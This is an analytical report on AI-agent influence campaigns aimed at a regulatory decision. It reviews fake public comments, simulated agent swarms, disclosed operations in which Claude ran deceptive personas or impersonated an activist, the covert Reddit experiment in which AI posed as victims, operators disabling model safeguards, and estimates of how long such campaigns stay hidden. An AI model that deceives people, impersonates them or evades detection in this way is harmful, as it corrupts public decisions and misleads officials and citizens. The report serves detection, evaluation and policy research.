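Identity checks also exclude real people with legitimate comments. A worker who knows the manufacturer's equipment leaks may not want to comment under her own name, and some residents lack the right documents or find the form too difficult. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after the fraud reports, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026), and the Southern California district is considering a secure portal.

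To confirm that comments are real, an agency can often do better by contacting a random sample of commenters soon after they write, while they still remember. Most commenters then don't have to do anything. But confirming by email proves little if an AI agent controls the mailbox, so the agency would need to contact at least some people another way, such as by post. That takes more staff time and is less likely to get replies from people who have moved or who distrust official letters.

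Agencies should be careful about judging comments by their wording. Real supporters of a campaign often copy its text, and opponents of a rule often use the same technical terms, as a writer in The Critic argues about another tobacco consultation. Supposed bots can also turn out to be human. A critic of research on vaping accounts on Twitter said that at least four of the "bots" were people she knew or had met, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*.

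The British government also asked all respondents about links to the tobacco industry. When setting policy, it did not consider the views in the 307 responses that disclosed a link. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry, and a question like this mainly identifies people who answer honestly.

An agency could give no weight to the number of comments. This is the most reliable defence against a flood of fake comments, but ordinary people would lose more influence than companies. The manufacturer can pay engineers to write a technical comment, while the residents near its plants may have little to offer except their numbers. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks could survey a random sample instead. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The agency would have to choose the participants itself, because bots can flood an open survey as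 easily as a consultation.

An agency that ignores the number of comments can still be misled by a single false technical comment. It also can't safely discard every comment it suspects AI wrote, because some will point out real mistakes, and a court may ask why the agency ignored them. But it can check the evidence behind a comment. If a commenter claims to run a small plant that can't afford the new equipment, the agency can ask for the plant's permit number and emissions records.

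## Networks of fake accounts run by AI agents

Fake accounts on social media work less directly than letters to the agency, which reach the people who write the rule. The manufacturer would use the accounts to address residents, local journalists and politicians, hoping that officials will eventually hear that the public opposes the emissions limit. It could hire people to run them, but AI agents could run many more accounts for the same money and keep each one active for all 18 months.

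### From scripted bots to AI swarms

Older bots follow fixed instructions, such as always reposting one account or replying with a set hashtag. They repeat themselves, so they are fairly easy to spot. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) explains that agents need only a goal and a list of teammates. They then write their own posts and copy whatever works for their teammates.

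*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers in *Science*, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to people's reactions. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

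One of the manufacturer's personas might be a retired welder who posts about fishing for eight months before she mentions the emissions limit. If her neighbours respond to her worries about jobs but ignore her remarks about equipment costs, the agent running the account can stop mentioning costs, and the other agents can learn from that. Because each agent adjusts to its own audience and checks in with a central system occasionally, nobody has to tell each account what to post, and an investigator might find few explicit orders.

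Schroeder and colleagues worry most about fake agreement. People judge what is true and normal partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's opinion is informative only if its members judge independently. In a made-up example, an official thinks there is a 2% chance that the new control equipment is unsafe, and each independent report of a fault multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent reports would raise the chance to 54%. If one company wrote all ten, they should raise it to 3% at most.

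The article describes other dangers that could affect a regulation. A swarm could harass scientists or journalists until they withdraw from public debate. It could also fill the web with false claims that later AI models learn in training, which might eventually affect the tools that officials use.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts and on how people respond to fake accounts. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets.

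### Two simulated campaigns

Researchers have built artificial social networks to study swarms of AI agents, because releasing a swarm on the public would be hard to justify. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten campaign agents among 40 simulated users on a simulated platform like X. Half of the users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them, and their profiles came from real Twitter accounts. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

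The team, based partly at the University of Southern California, compared three levels of coordination. In the first, the team gave the campaign agents only the goal. In the second, it also told them who their teammates were. In the third, the agents held a strategy session every five rounds, in which each made three suggestions and a separate agent turned them into a list of five priorities. The team ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

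| Average result | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' reposts per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

When the agents only knew who their teammates were, they supported one another about as much as when they held strategy sessions, even though no one had told them to. The benefit outside the group was smaller, as ordinary users reposted the campaign more but didn't comment more often, and its audience didn't become more diverse. According to Ballon, the team found consistent results when it repeated the simulation with 500 agents.

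The agents' writing was also less varied than the warnings about swarms suggest. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the campaign agents' posts averaged about 0.9 and ordinary users' posts about 0.62. Some of that gap is unavoidable when ten accounts promote the same candidate, but an operator who wants the accounts to sound like different people probably has to make a deliberate effort.

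*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the second simulation, which was much bigger and tried to measure changes in opinion. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the Science article. The simulation placed 1,000 operator agents among 10,000 simulated users, with a manager agent that sent the operators private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience to adapting the message. For each run, the researchers repeated the simulation with the same users but no operators or manager, then subtracted any change in opinion in that second run from the change in the first.

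Over 13 matched pairs, a campaign with two aims raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three effects were statistically significant. The team also ran the software with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators, mainly to show that the software could run at that scale.

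These figures depend heavily on a formula that the researchers chose. When a simulated user sees a relevant post, a language model rates the post, and the software then changes the user's opinion by:

**persuasiveness × trust in the source × the rater's confidence × repetition weight × personal weight × update rate**

The change in opinion is positive if the post supports the idea and negative if it opposes it. In a made-up example with a persuasiveness of 0.5, trust of 0.4, confidence of 0.8, an update rate of 0.05 and the other two factors at 1, each post moves opinion by 0.008 points. In the campaign against public institutions, the software processed about 60 views per user. Sixty such posts would add up to 0.48 points, or 0.96 if the researchers had picked an update rate of 0.1. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

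Simulations like these can show that agents can run a campaign from start to finish without people, and researchers can use them to compare ways of organising one. They can't show how a town would react, because the simulated users are language models and lack the local knowledge that residents could use to spot a fake account, such as the fact that nobody near the plant has met the welder. The campaigns were also very large relative to their audiences, with one operator for every ten users in IO Factory and one for every four in the USC study. At IO Factory's ratio, a campaign aimed at a million people would need 100,000 fake accounts.

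### The influence service of 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) disclosed the best-documented early case of AI running fake accounts as well as writing for them. A commercial service used Claude to manage 100 personas on Facebook and X, according to The Hacker News. Claude decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real person's post, and wrote replies in the persona's voice and language. Structured files recorded each persona's traits and past activity. The accounts were instructed to answer with humour or sarcasm when people accused them of being bots.

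The service appeared to have clients in several countries and ran at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. This campaign came closest to the manufacturer's aim, but its criticism was general, with no sign that it targeted a particular rule.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nobody has shown that the service changed anyone's opinion. Engagement can be as little as liking a stranger's post, which the stranger may not notice. The operators seem to have valued long-lasting accounts over viral posts, so a lack of viral posts wouldn't mean the service had failed by their standards.

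### The campaigns of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely downloadable Chinese models to build agents that handled every stage of an influence campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards. Most of the account came from unnamed US officials and security researchers, who traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

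The same sources called the campaigns crude. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, shared popular memes and criticised the Republican Party. They also tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to a version of the story in The Indian Express.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, disputes the description of its work. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for defensive research, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*. IntelEye's accounts discussed the coming Israeli election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Posting on both sides could be part of an experiment or an attempt to inflame the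 debate.

According to the Israeli news site ynet, Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had bought about 10,000 accounts and activated about 1,000. The model chose the topics and wrote the posts without direct human involvement. Sellek conceded that the company should have told the platforms. If he is right about the purchase, people supplied the accounts, so IntelEye's agents did not handle quite every stage. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that he also said the accounts had limited success in engaging users. A company playing down its role would have reason to say this, but investigators have found similar results elsewhere.

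A spokesperson for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Times that the activity looked like a coordinated attempt to create fake accounts on several platforms, and that Meta's automatic systems had removed most of them. Meta had separately described a commercial operation in Israel as having a "fairly sophisticated setup". The Times linked that operation to the second Israeli campaign but did not name the company behind it.

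### How far other campaigns have spread

One in four of the foreign disinformation operations that the European Union's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools, according to *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move* (Mako, 2026). But many operators use AI mainly to write posts or build software, and make the important decisions themselves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category Six is the widest reach. Four of the nine involved paid work or tried to influence public policy:

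| Operation | Size | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency working for paying clients | About 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Wrote or rewrote articles; the sites published at least 8,913 in about 20 languages | Category Two; little visible engagement |
| A Turkish company selling election services in Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts | Built the software that ran the accounts, and rewrote news stories | Category Two; no sign of reaching real communities |
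| An unidentified operator in Kenya posting about electricity prices and party politics | Batches of 50 posts | Made prepared messages look spontaneous | Category One; no sign of reaching real people |
| An operator linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts | Wrote testimony for a UN meeting and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament | Category Three; effect on policy unconfirmed |

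In a fifth operation, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to pose as him in live private conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him. The agents kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved the work.

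Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came from Russian state media, which already had radio stations and broadcast channels. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign aimed directly at a policy debate, in which people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI, which has its own interest in data centres, found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

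This record probably understates what such networks can achieve. AI companies often catch campaigns while the operators are still preparing them, and they can't see campaigns that run on downloaded models. A network that gained a real audience undetected would be missing from all of these reports.

### Does more output mean more influence?

Current debate centres on the gap between the size of these networks and their visible results. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the research company Graphika, found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but argues that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The evidence so far mostly supports that caution.

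An older Russian operation also shows that posting in high volume can achieve little. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result, but argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that its human staff were expensive and slow to learn from mistakes. Agents could try many versions of a message and quickly spread the most successful ones.

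But agents need a large audience to learn which posts work better. If one version of a post gets a response from 1% of the people who see it and another gets 1.2%, detecting that difference reliably takes about 43,000 views of each version. The whole Iranian network had fewer than 80,000 followers, and the manufacturer's welder might have 200. The agents would also learn only which posts get reactions, and a post that is popular with people who already hate regulation may do nothing to change an official's mind.

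A different reply is that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion, as Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University argue in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They studied 11 false stories that a Russian campaign spread about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Most of the stories contained a word that people hadn't previously used about him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how many posts about Zelenskyy on X included it. In the week after each story appeared, it made up about 8% of the posts about him on average.

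Linvill argues that this can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. The manufacturer could therefore influence an official by making it seem that everyone is discussing job losses, whether or not residents really fear for their jobs.

The Clemson study is good evidence that false stories can take over part of a conversation, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because the Russian campaign mostly relied on influencers who already had followers. Its word counts also include people who repeat a story to mock or correct it, and it didn't test whether any policymaker misread the conversation. IO Factory suggests that the amount of conversation can be a poor guide to changes in opinion. Its simulated users posted about Russia three times as often as about eating insects, but their opinions on the two subjects moved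 by the same amount.

In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, former CIA officer Anthony Vinci expects agents to persuade people directly. He compares them to intelligence officers who win someone over through long personal contact, and thinks their main advantages are that they are interactive and can tailor a message to one person. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation made AI more persuasive, but tailoring hardly helped. Their participants had also agreed to talk about politics, whereas a stranger on Facebook can ignore an agent's messages.

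DiResta's caution and the Clemson findings are compatible, since a campaign might change what people discuss with little effect on their opinions. The largest effects seem to come from access to an existing audience, which new fake accounts lack.

### From online opinion to a decision

Popularity alone would not let a network change the emissions limit. Enough of the right people would have to see the posts and change their minds, or at least join the discussion. Someone involved in the rule would then have to notice the reaction, believe it is real and act on it.

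Reaching a specific audience is harder than reaching a large one. If the Iranian network's followers were spread evenly across the United States, an area with a million residents would contain about 240 of them, and some of those might be bots. Personas can more easily make up a large share of the discussion when the subject is narrow. If a local rule attracts only 200 other posts a month, 20 personas who each post once a week would write about 30% of the total. But a discussion that small may have hardly any readers.

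There is little evidence on whether the posts change real people's opinions. None of the reports on the real AI operations described here includes measurements of the audience's opinions before and after.

Some operators try to reach decision-makers directly instead of through the public. The Iranian accounts tagged politicians, and the operator linked to the Emirates compiled files on European lawmakers. There is no public evidence that any of those politicians changed position as a result.

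The last step, in which an official's impression affects her decision, has the least evidence. The Kenyan posts concerned a real decision, but they praised a minister for having already stopped an increase in electricity prices. Like the influencers who defended chip sales, they could at most have protected an existing policy.

An American agency also can't defend a rule in court by citing its popularity online, so online pressure would probably have to work through a political appointee or a member of Congress. The manufacturer might benefit, but it would lose the advantage of a rule that few people are watching. An elected local board is an easier target for online pressure, as it is for fabricated comments.

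Researchers could fill some of these gaps without running a covert campaign. When a platform removes a network and publishes the account names, researchers could request agencies' emails and media summaries from the same period and check whether staff had passed the posts on. They could also give officials identical technical files on a mock rule and vary only the summary of online opinion. If the officials recommended the same limit regardless of the summary, fake accounts would look like a poor use of the manufacturer's money, at least for influencing agency staff.

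## How long such a campaign can stay hidden

Personas, letters and paid experts lose most of their value to the manufacturer once officials learn who is behind them. The earlier estimate of the campaign's worth assumed a 40% chance of hiding the manufacturer's role for 18 months. Nobody has measured the real chance, which depends heavily on what the manufacturer is trying to hide and from whom.

### What has to stay secret

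The company can openly oppose the emissions limit, since everyone expects it to. But it needs to hide its link to people who seem independent, the coordination among them and perhaps its use of AI.

Exposing some of these secrets would hurt the campaign more than exposing others. An official learns little from finding out that AI wrote a resident's letter, because plenty of real residents write with AI. If she finds out that 40 letters came from one operator, she will stop treating them as 40 opinions, even if she never discovers who paid. Revealing the sponsor does the most damage to the credibility of a supposedly independent engineer, whose cost estimates she may have trusted without checking.

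Parts of a covert campaign can also be exposed at different times. When Southern California's air board rejected its gas appliance rules, Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* named the gas utility SoCalGas as part of the coalition leading the opposition. The disputed emails became news eight months later.

A campaign may not need to stay secret for long. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) discusses David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so later exposure doesn't mean they failed. The manufacturer would need to keep its campaign hidden for at least the 18 months until the final rule. If an environmental group then sues, exposure during the lawsuit could give the group grounds to ask the agency to reopen the decision. But the court will mainly judge the agency's written reasons, and if those hold up without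 the deceptive material, the weaker limit may survive.

The company would want secrecy for longer than that, because penalties can come late. New York's attorney general published the findings on the fake net neutrality comments more than three years after the vote.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose that in any month there is a chance *h* that someone exposes the campaign, if nobody has done so already. If *h* stays constant, the chance of staying hidden for *m* months is:

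**P(hidden) = (1 − h)^m**

| Monthly chance of exposure | Hidden for 18 months | Hidden for 36 months, including a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 16% |
| 10% | 15% | 2% |

The earlier assumption of 40% therefore amounts to a risk of about 5% a month.

The risk rises with the size of the campaign. If each message has a 0.05% chance of exposing everything, 20 messages a month give an *h* of 1%, and 100 messages give about 5%. Extra accounts add risk even if they post very little, because investigators can compare them with one another. Ten accounts make 45 pairs that might share a revealing habit, and 100 accounts make 4,950. Extra targets add risk too, because two officials who have heard from the same "retired engineer" may tell each other about it.

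In practice *h* won't stay constant. It probably rises as the decision approaches and opponents read the file more closely, and it may rise again afterward when the losing side tries to find out why it lost. The company also doesn't know its *h*. Suppose it thinks 1% and 9% a month are equally likely. Its chance of staying hidden for 18 months is 83% at the lower rate and 18% at the higher one, which average to 51%. Using the average rate of 5% would give only 40%.

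### Does somebody always talk?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned the old idea that somebody always talks into a formula. In his model, *N* people know a secret, and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any year, on purpose or by accident. A single leak exposes everything. After *t* years, the chance of exposure is:

**L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))**

The term 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year, and Grimes uses it as the yearly rate of exposure.

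To estimate *p*, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each of three real scandals came out, and worked backwards. The PRISM surveillance programme at America's National Security Agency (NSA) involved up to 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, which gave a *p* of about four in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. The FBI's use of unsound forensic science involved 500 people and stayed secret for six years, which gave about 245 in a million. At the lowest of these rates, a secret shared by about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of coming out within five years.

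Hagen objects that three exposed scandals can't represent the secrets nobody has found, which would make *p* too high. Grimes had acknowledged this, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Those headcounts make *p* too low, because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that the people who exposed these scandals weren't conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed misconduct at the FBI's laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly reply that Whitehurst was still an insider.

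The mathematics also has limits. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) revised his equations for groups that change in size but left the results for constant groups unchanged. In the model for constant groups, the yearly rate of exposure can never exceed one, so even a secret known to the whole country would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. For small groups, the predicted times are so long that they are hard to believe. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates that a secret kept by 100 conspirators would take about 7,327 years to reach 95%.

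The manufacturer's group would be smaller still. Suppose a campaign run by people needs 50 who know the truth, and one run by agents needs five. Grimes mentions that 28 FBI agents worked on hair analysis, one part of the forensic scandal, and using 28 people instead of 500 raises *p* to about 0.44% a year. Over 18 months, the model then gives:

| Basis for *p* | Chance of a leak with 50 people | Chance of a leak with five people |
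|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 30,000 people | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| FBI, 500 people | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| FBI, 28 people | 26% | 3% |

On Grimes's own figures, leaks from staff pose little risk, so replacing staff with AI gains the company almost nothing. If far fewer people knew about the scandals than he assumed, the gain could be large. The last row seems closer to the truth for covert political work, because people involved in the recent influencer campaign readily spoke to reporters.

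### Fewer people, more records

Even that gain applies only to leaks from insiders, and Grimes deliberately left outside investigators out of his model. Suppose that outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing the campaign each month. Based on the last row of the table, a campaign with 50 insiders would then have a 30% chance of staying hidden for 18 months, and one with five insiders would have a 38% chance. If the agents' extra activity raised the outside risk from 5% to about 6.4% a month, the smaller group would lose its advantage.

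The agents would also create written evidence that human staff can sometimes avoid by memorizing plans and taking instructions in person. An agent needs written notes, and its stored history might also contain every draft and its reasons for choosing one lie over another, all dated.

The company that supplies the model may also hold some of this evidence. Its staff may look for misuse without waiting for a complaint, which led Anthropic to report the 2025 influence service that ran 100 personas. Investigators can also demand records, though this helps only if the provider has kept them. In September 2026, for example, California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over unrelated incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Payment records are less useful because they can show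 that the manufacturer bought an AI service but not how the manufacturer used it, and thousands of companies buy the same service for ordinary work.

A whistleblower with a guilty conscience can start an investigation when nobody suspects anything, while a log file usually stays unread until somebody has a reason to open it. But the whistleblower may have seen only part of the campaign, and the company can call her a disgruntled former employee. Hagen argues that confessions and leaks about conspiracies in general often fail to convince anyone. A complete log of the agents' activity would be much harder to dismiss.

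Using AI therefore probably makes a campaign less likely to be exposed by an insider, and more likely to be proven once someone starts investigating. This suits a company that cares only about the 18 months before the decision, but it is worse for executives who could face prosecution years later.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. This came close to a field test of whether such accounts could stay hidden. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

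The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best, which a researcher checked for harmful content before it went up. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that in some replies the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The two most successful versions earned deltas for 17% and 18% of their comments, compared with 3% for human commenters. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

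The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, while the archive released later contains 1,532.

Nobody had caught the researchers when they told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as a step in their approved study plan. The moderators told users on April 26 in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

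Reddit's chief legal officer said the company hadn't known about the experiment either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Yet Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, and only 13 of roughly 34 were still active when the moderators published their list. Reddit may have caught many of the accounts one at a time without realising they were connected, which would leave a campaign smaller but still secret.

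One experiment that stayed secret for four months is weak evidence about the monthly risk. Even if *h* had been 20%, the experiment would have had a 41% chance of staying hidden that long. It was also easier to hide than the manufacturer's campaign would be. The archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely had to keep up a long exchange, and they wrote to strangers on a forum where people don't use their real names. The manufacturer's personas would deal with the same few officials for 18 months.

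Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive in *How Far Did They Go?* and found patterns that individual readers had apparently missed. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience of its own in 43% of the comments, appealed to outside sources such as laws or research in about 75%, and expressed some disagreement or correction in 93%. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The size of the difference is uncertain because Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and didn't compare them with human replies in the same discussions.

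A pattern like this is much more useful for describing a known group of accounts than for finding an unknown one. Suppose AI writes 1% of a forum's comments, and that 75% of AI comments and 20% of human ones cite outside sources. Only about 4% of the comments that cite sources would then come from AI. In a rulemaking, citations would be an even weaker clue, because any good technical comment includes them.

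### How known campaigns came to light

The cases in earlier sections came out in a variety of ways, and mostly only in part:

| Campaign | What exposed it | When | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on Bay Area air rules | Ten people denied writing letters sent in their names | While the rules were under review | Whether AI wrote the letters |
| Emails on Southern California air rules | Staff checks, then public records requests by journalists | Eight months after the vote | Who paid, and how many emails were unauthorised |
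| Bot responses on British vape policy | Technical traces that officials found | Before officials analysed the remaining responses | Who was responsible |
| Influencers promoting chip sales | Codes in shared links, which a journalist traced | After more than a year of posts | Who most of the clients were |
| The 2025 influence service | An AI provider's investigation | After at least four campaigns | Who the clients were |
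| The Reddit experiment | The researchers' own message | After about four months | The researchers' names |

The sponsor's identity is usually the last thing to come out, if it ever does. Impersonated people can say they didn't write a letter, but they don't know who did. A platform can see that accounts behave alike, and an AI provider can see what its customer asked for, but that customer may be a contractor working for the sponsor. Identifying the sponsor usually takes legal powers or access to the contractor's files.

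Detecting a campaign quickly matters as much as being certain about it. Officials who check submissions as they arrive can act before the decision, as the British health department did. Journalists who rely on records requests often can't, because they need a reason to ask and then have to wait for the documents. An agency could shorten the delay by publishing comments and details of bulk senders, with private information removed, while a consultation is still open. Residents could then search for their own names before the vote instead of after it, as they did in Southern California.

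Similar wording has also been a clue. Planning Magazine reports that a series of similar emails about the gas pipeline led county commissioners in North Carolina to suspect a larger campaign. However, language models make this clue less dependable.

### The campaigns nobody has found

These cases were all exposed. Hagen, following Coady, notes that nobody can work out what share of conspiracies get exposed, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden.

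Even the length of known campaigns is a poor guide to how many stay hidden. If *h*, the monthly chance of exposure, is 5%, about 60% of campaigns come to light within 18 months, after eight months on average. If *h* is 1%, only 17% come to light in that time, after nine months on average. A researcher who saw only the exposed campaigns could hardly tell the two cases apart, although most campaigns stay hidden in the second.

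The known campaigns were probably clumsier than any that remain hidden. Some used real people's names, some sent thousands of messages, and some relied on an AI company that was watching for abuse. A few fake experts who corresponded politely with agency staff would have shown none of these signs. The lack of known cases of this kind doesn't show that many exist, because it could mean either that they are well hidden or that hardly anyone has tried.

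Comparing independent investigations could help estimate how many covert campaigns go undetected. Suppose a platform finds 40 covert networks, an AI provider finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The provider has found 30% of the platform's networks. If the two searches are independent, it has probably found about 30% of all networks, which suggests a total of about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method would still miss campaigns that neither investigator could see, including those that used neither the platform nor the provider's models.

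Agencies could measure more directly how much they miss. With its leaders' approval, an agency could set up a mock consultation, have an outside team add a known number of fake comments and false experts, and record how many the staff noticed and how long they took. Max Weiss's 1,001 machine-written comments to the US government in 2019 were an informal version of this test. Repeating the mock consultation over several months, with personas that answered follow-up questions, would give the first real estimate of *h* for the quiet kind of campaign the manufacturer would be most likely to run.

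## How AI developers test models for this capability

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, was an early proposal for such tests. The team, which included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed nine abilities that developers should look for, covering much of what the manufacturer's campaign would need. One was "political strategy", the ability to understand and plan around many political actors well enough to help someone gain influence. Persuasion, deception and long-horizon planning were listed separately.

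Political strategy is the ability most relevant to the manufacturer's problem. The manufacturer's agents would have to work out that career staff care about installation times, that White House reviewers care about costs, and that a conspicuous campaign might attract Congress's attention. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a model with this ability might do well in forecasting competitions about world affairs or political negotiations. Forecasts are easy to score, but a model could predict a vote accurately without knowing how to change it.

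### What happened to the idea

Developers later published safety frameworks, policies that set out the abilities they will track and what they will do when a model reaches a certain level. The frameworks covered persuasion and manipulation more than political strategy.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In one test, OpenAI compared models' arguments with human replies from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their secret experiment. In another, a model tried to talk a second model into giving it money. Neither test required the model to plan beyond a single conversation.

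OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework also limited tracking to severe risks, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The manufacturer has $200 million at stake, about a thousandth of that financial threshold.

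OpenAI's approach is defensible because the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who receives a message and whether they trust the sender, which a test before release can't reveal. Investigators can at least see what real customers are trying to do, but they start only once the model is in use and see only activity on the company's own services.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for harmful manipulation, meaning AI that distorts people's beliefs or behaviour through deception or targeted persuasion. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. DeepMind treated the threshold as exploratory and said it put the company's research on manipulation into practice. Its experiments with Gemini measured part of this ability, but only in single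 conversations.

DeepMind's threshold also requires severe harm, so neither company designed its framework for a case as small as weakening one emissions limit. A model might be able to weaken dozens of obscure rules without reaching a threshold meant for catastrophes.

### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic's approach comes closer to testing whole campaigns. Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets two tiers for harmful manipulation. Anthropic describes them in the system card (its report on how it tested the models) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.1.

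A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

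Whether the manufacturer's campaign meets the 10% limit on oversight depends on how oversight is measured. Suppose the campaign has 40 critical steps and an employee reviews the ten that are irreversible. If oversight means the share of steps that a person checks, the figure is 25% and the campaign falls short of Tier 2. If it means working time, and each review takes two hours, the employee contributes 20 hours to a campaign that would take a consultant 1,000, which is 2% and well within the limit. On the earlier assumptions, the review could raise the campaign's chance of success from 44% to 67%. A definition based on steps would therefore exclude the more dangerous version of the campaign from Tier 2 because it has more human help.

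Tier 1 has a different problem, which is that a campaign built around three plausible experts needs very little infrastructure, whereas a network of 1,000 fake accounts depends heavily on it.

### A campaign in a simulated world

To see how close a model is to Tier 2, Anthropic has it run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. The model has tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track how posts perform. The simulation also includes obstacles, such as account bans and limits on how often the model can act, so it has to adapt to keep the campaign running.

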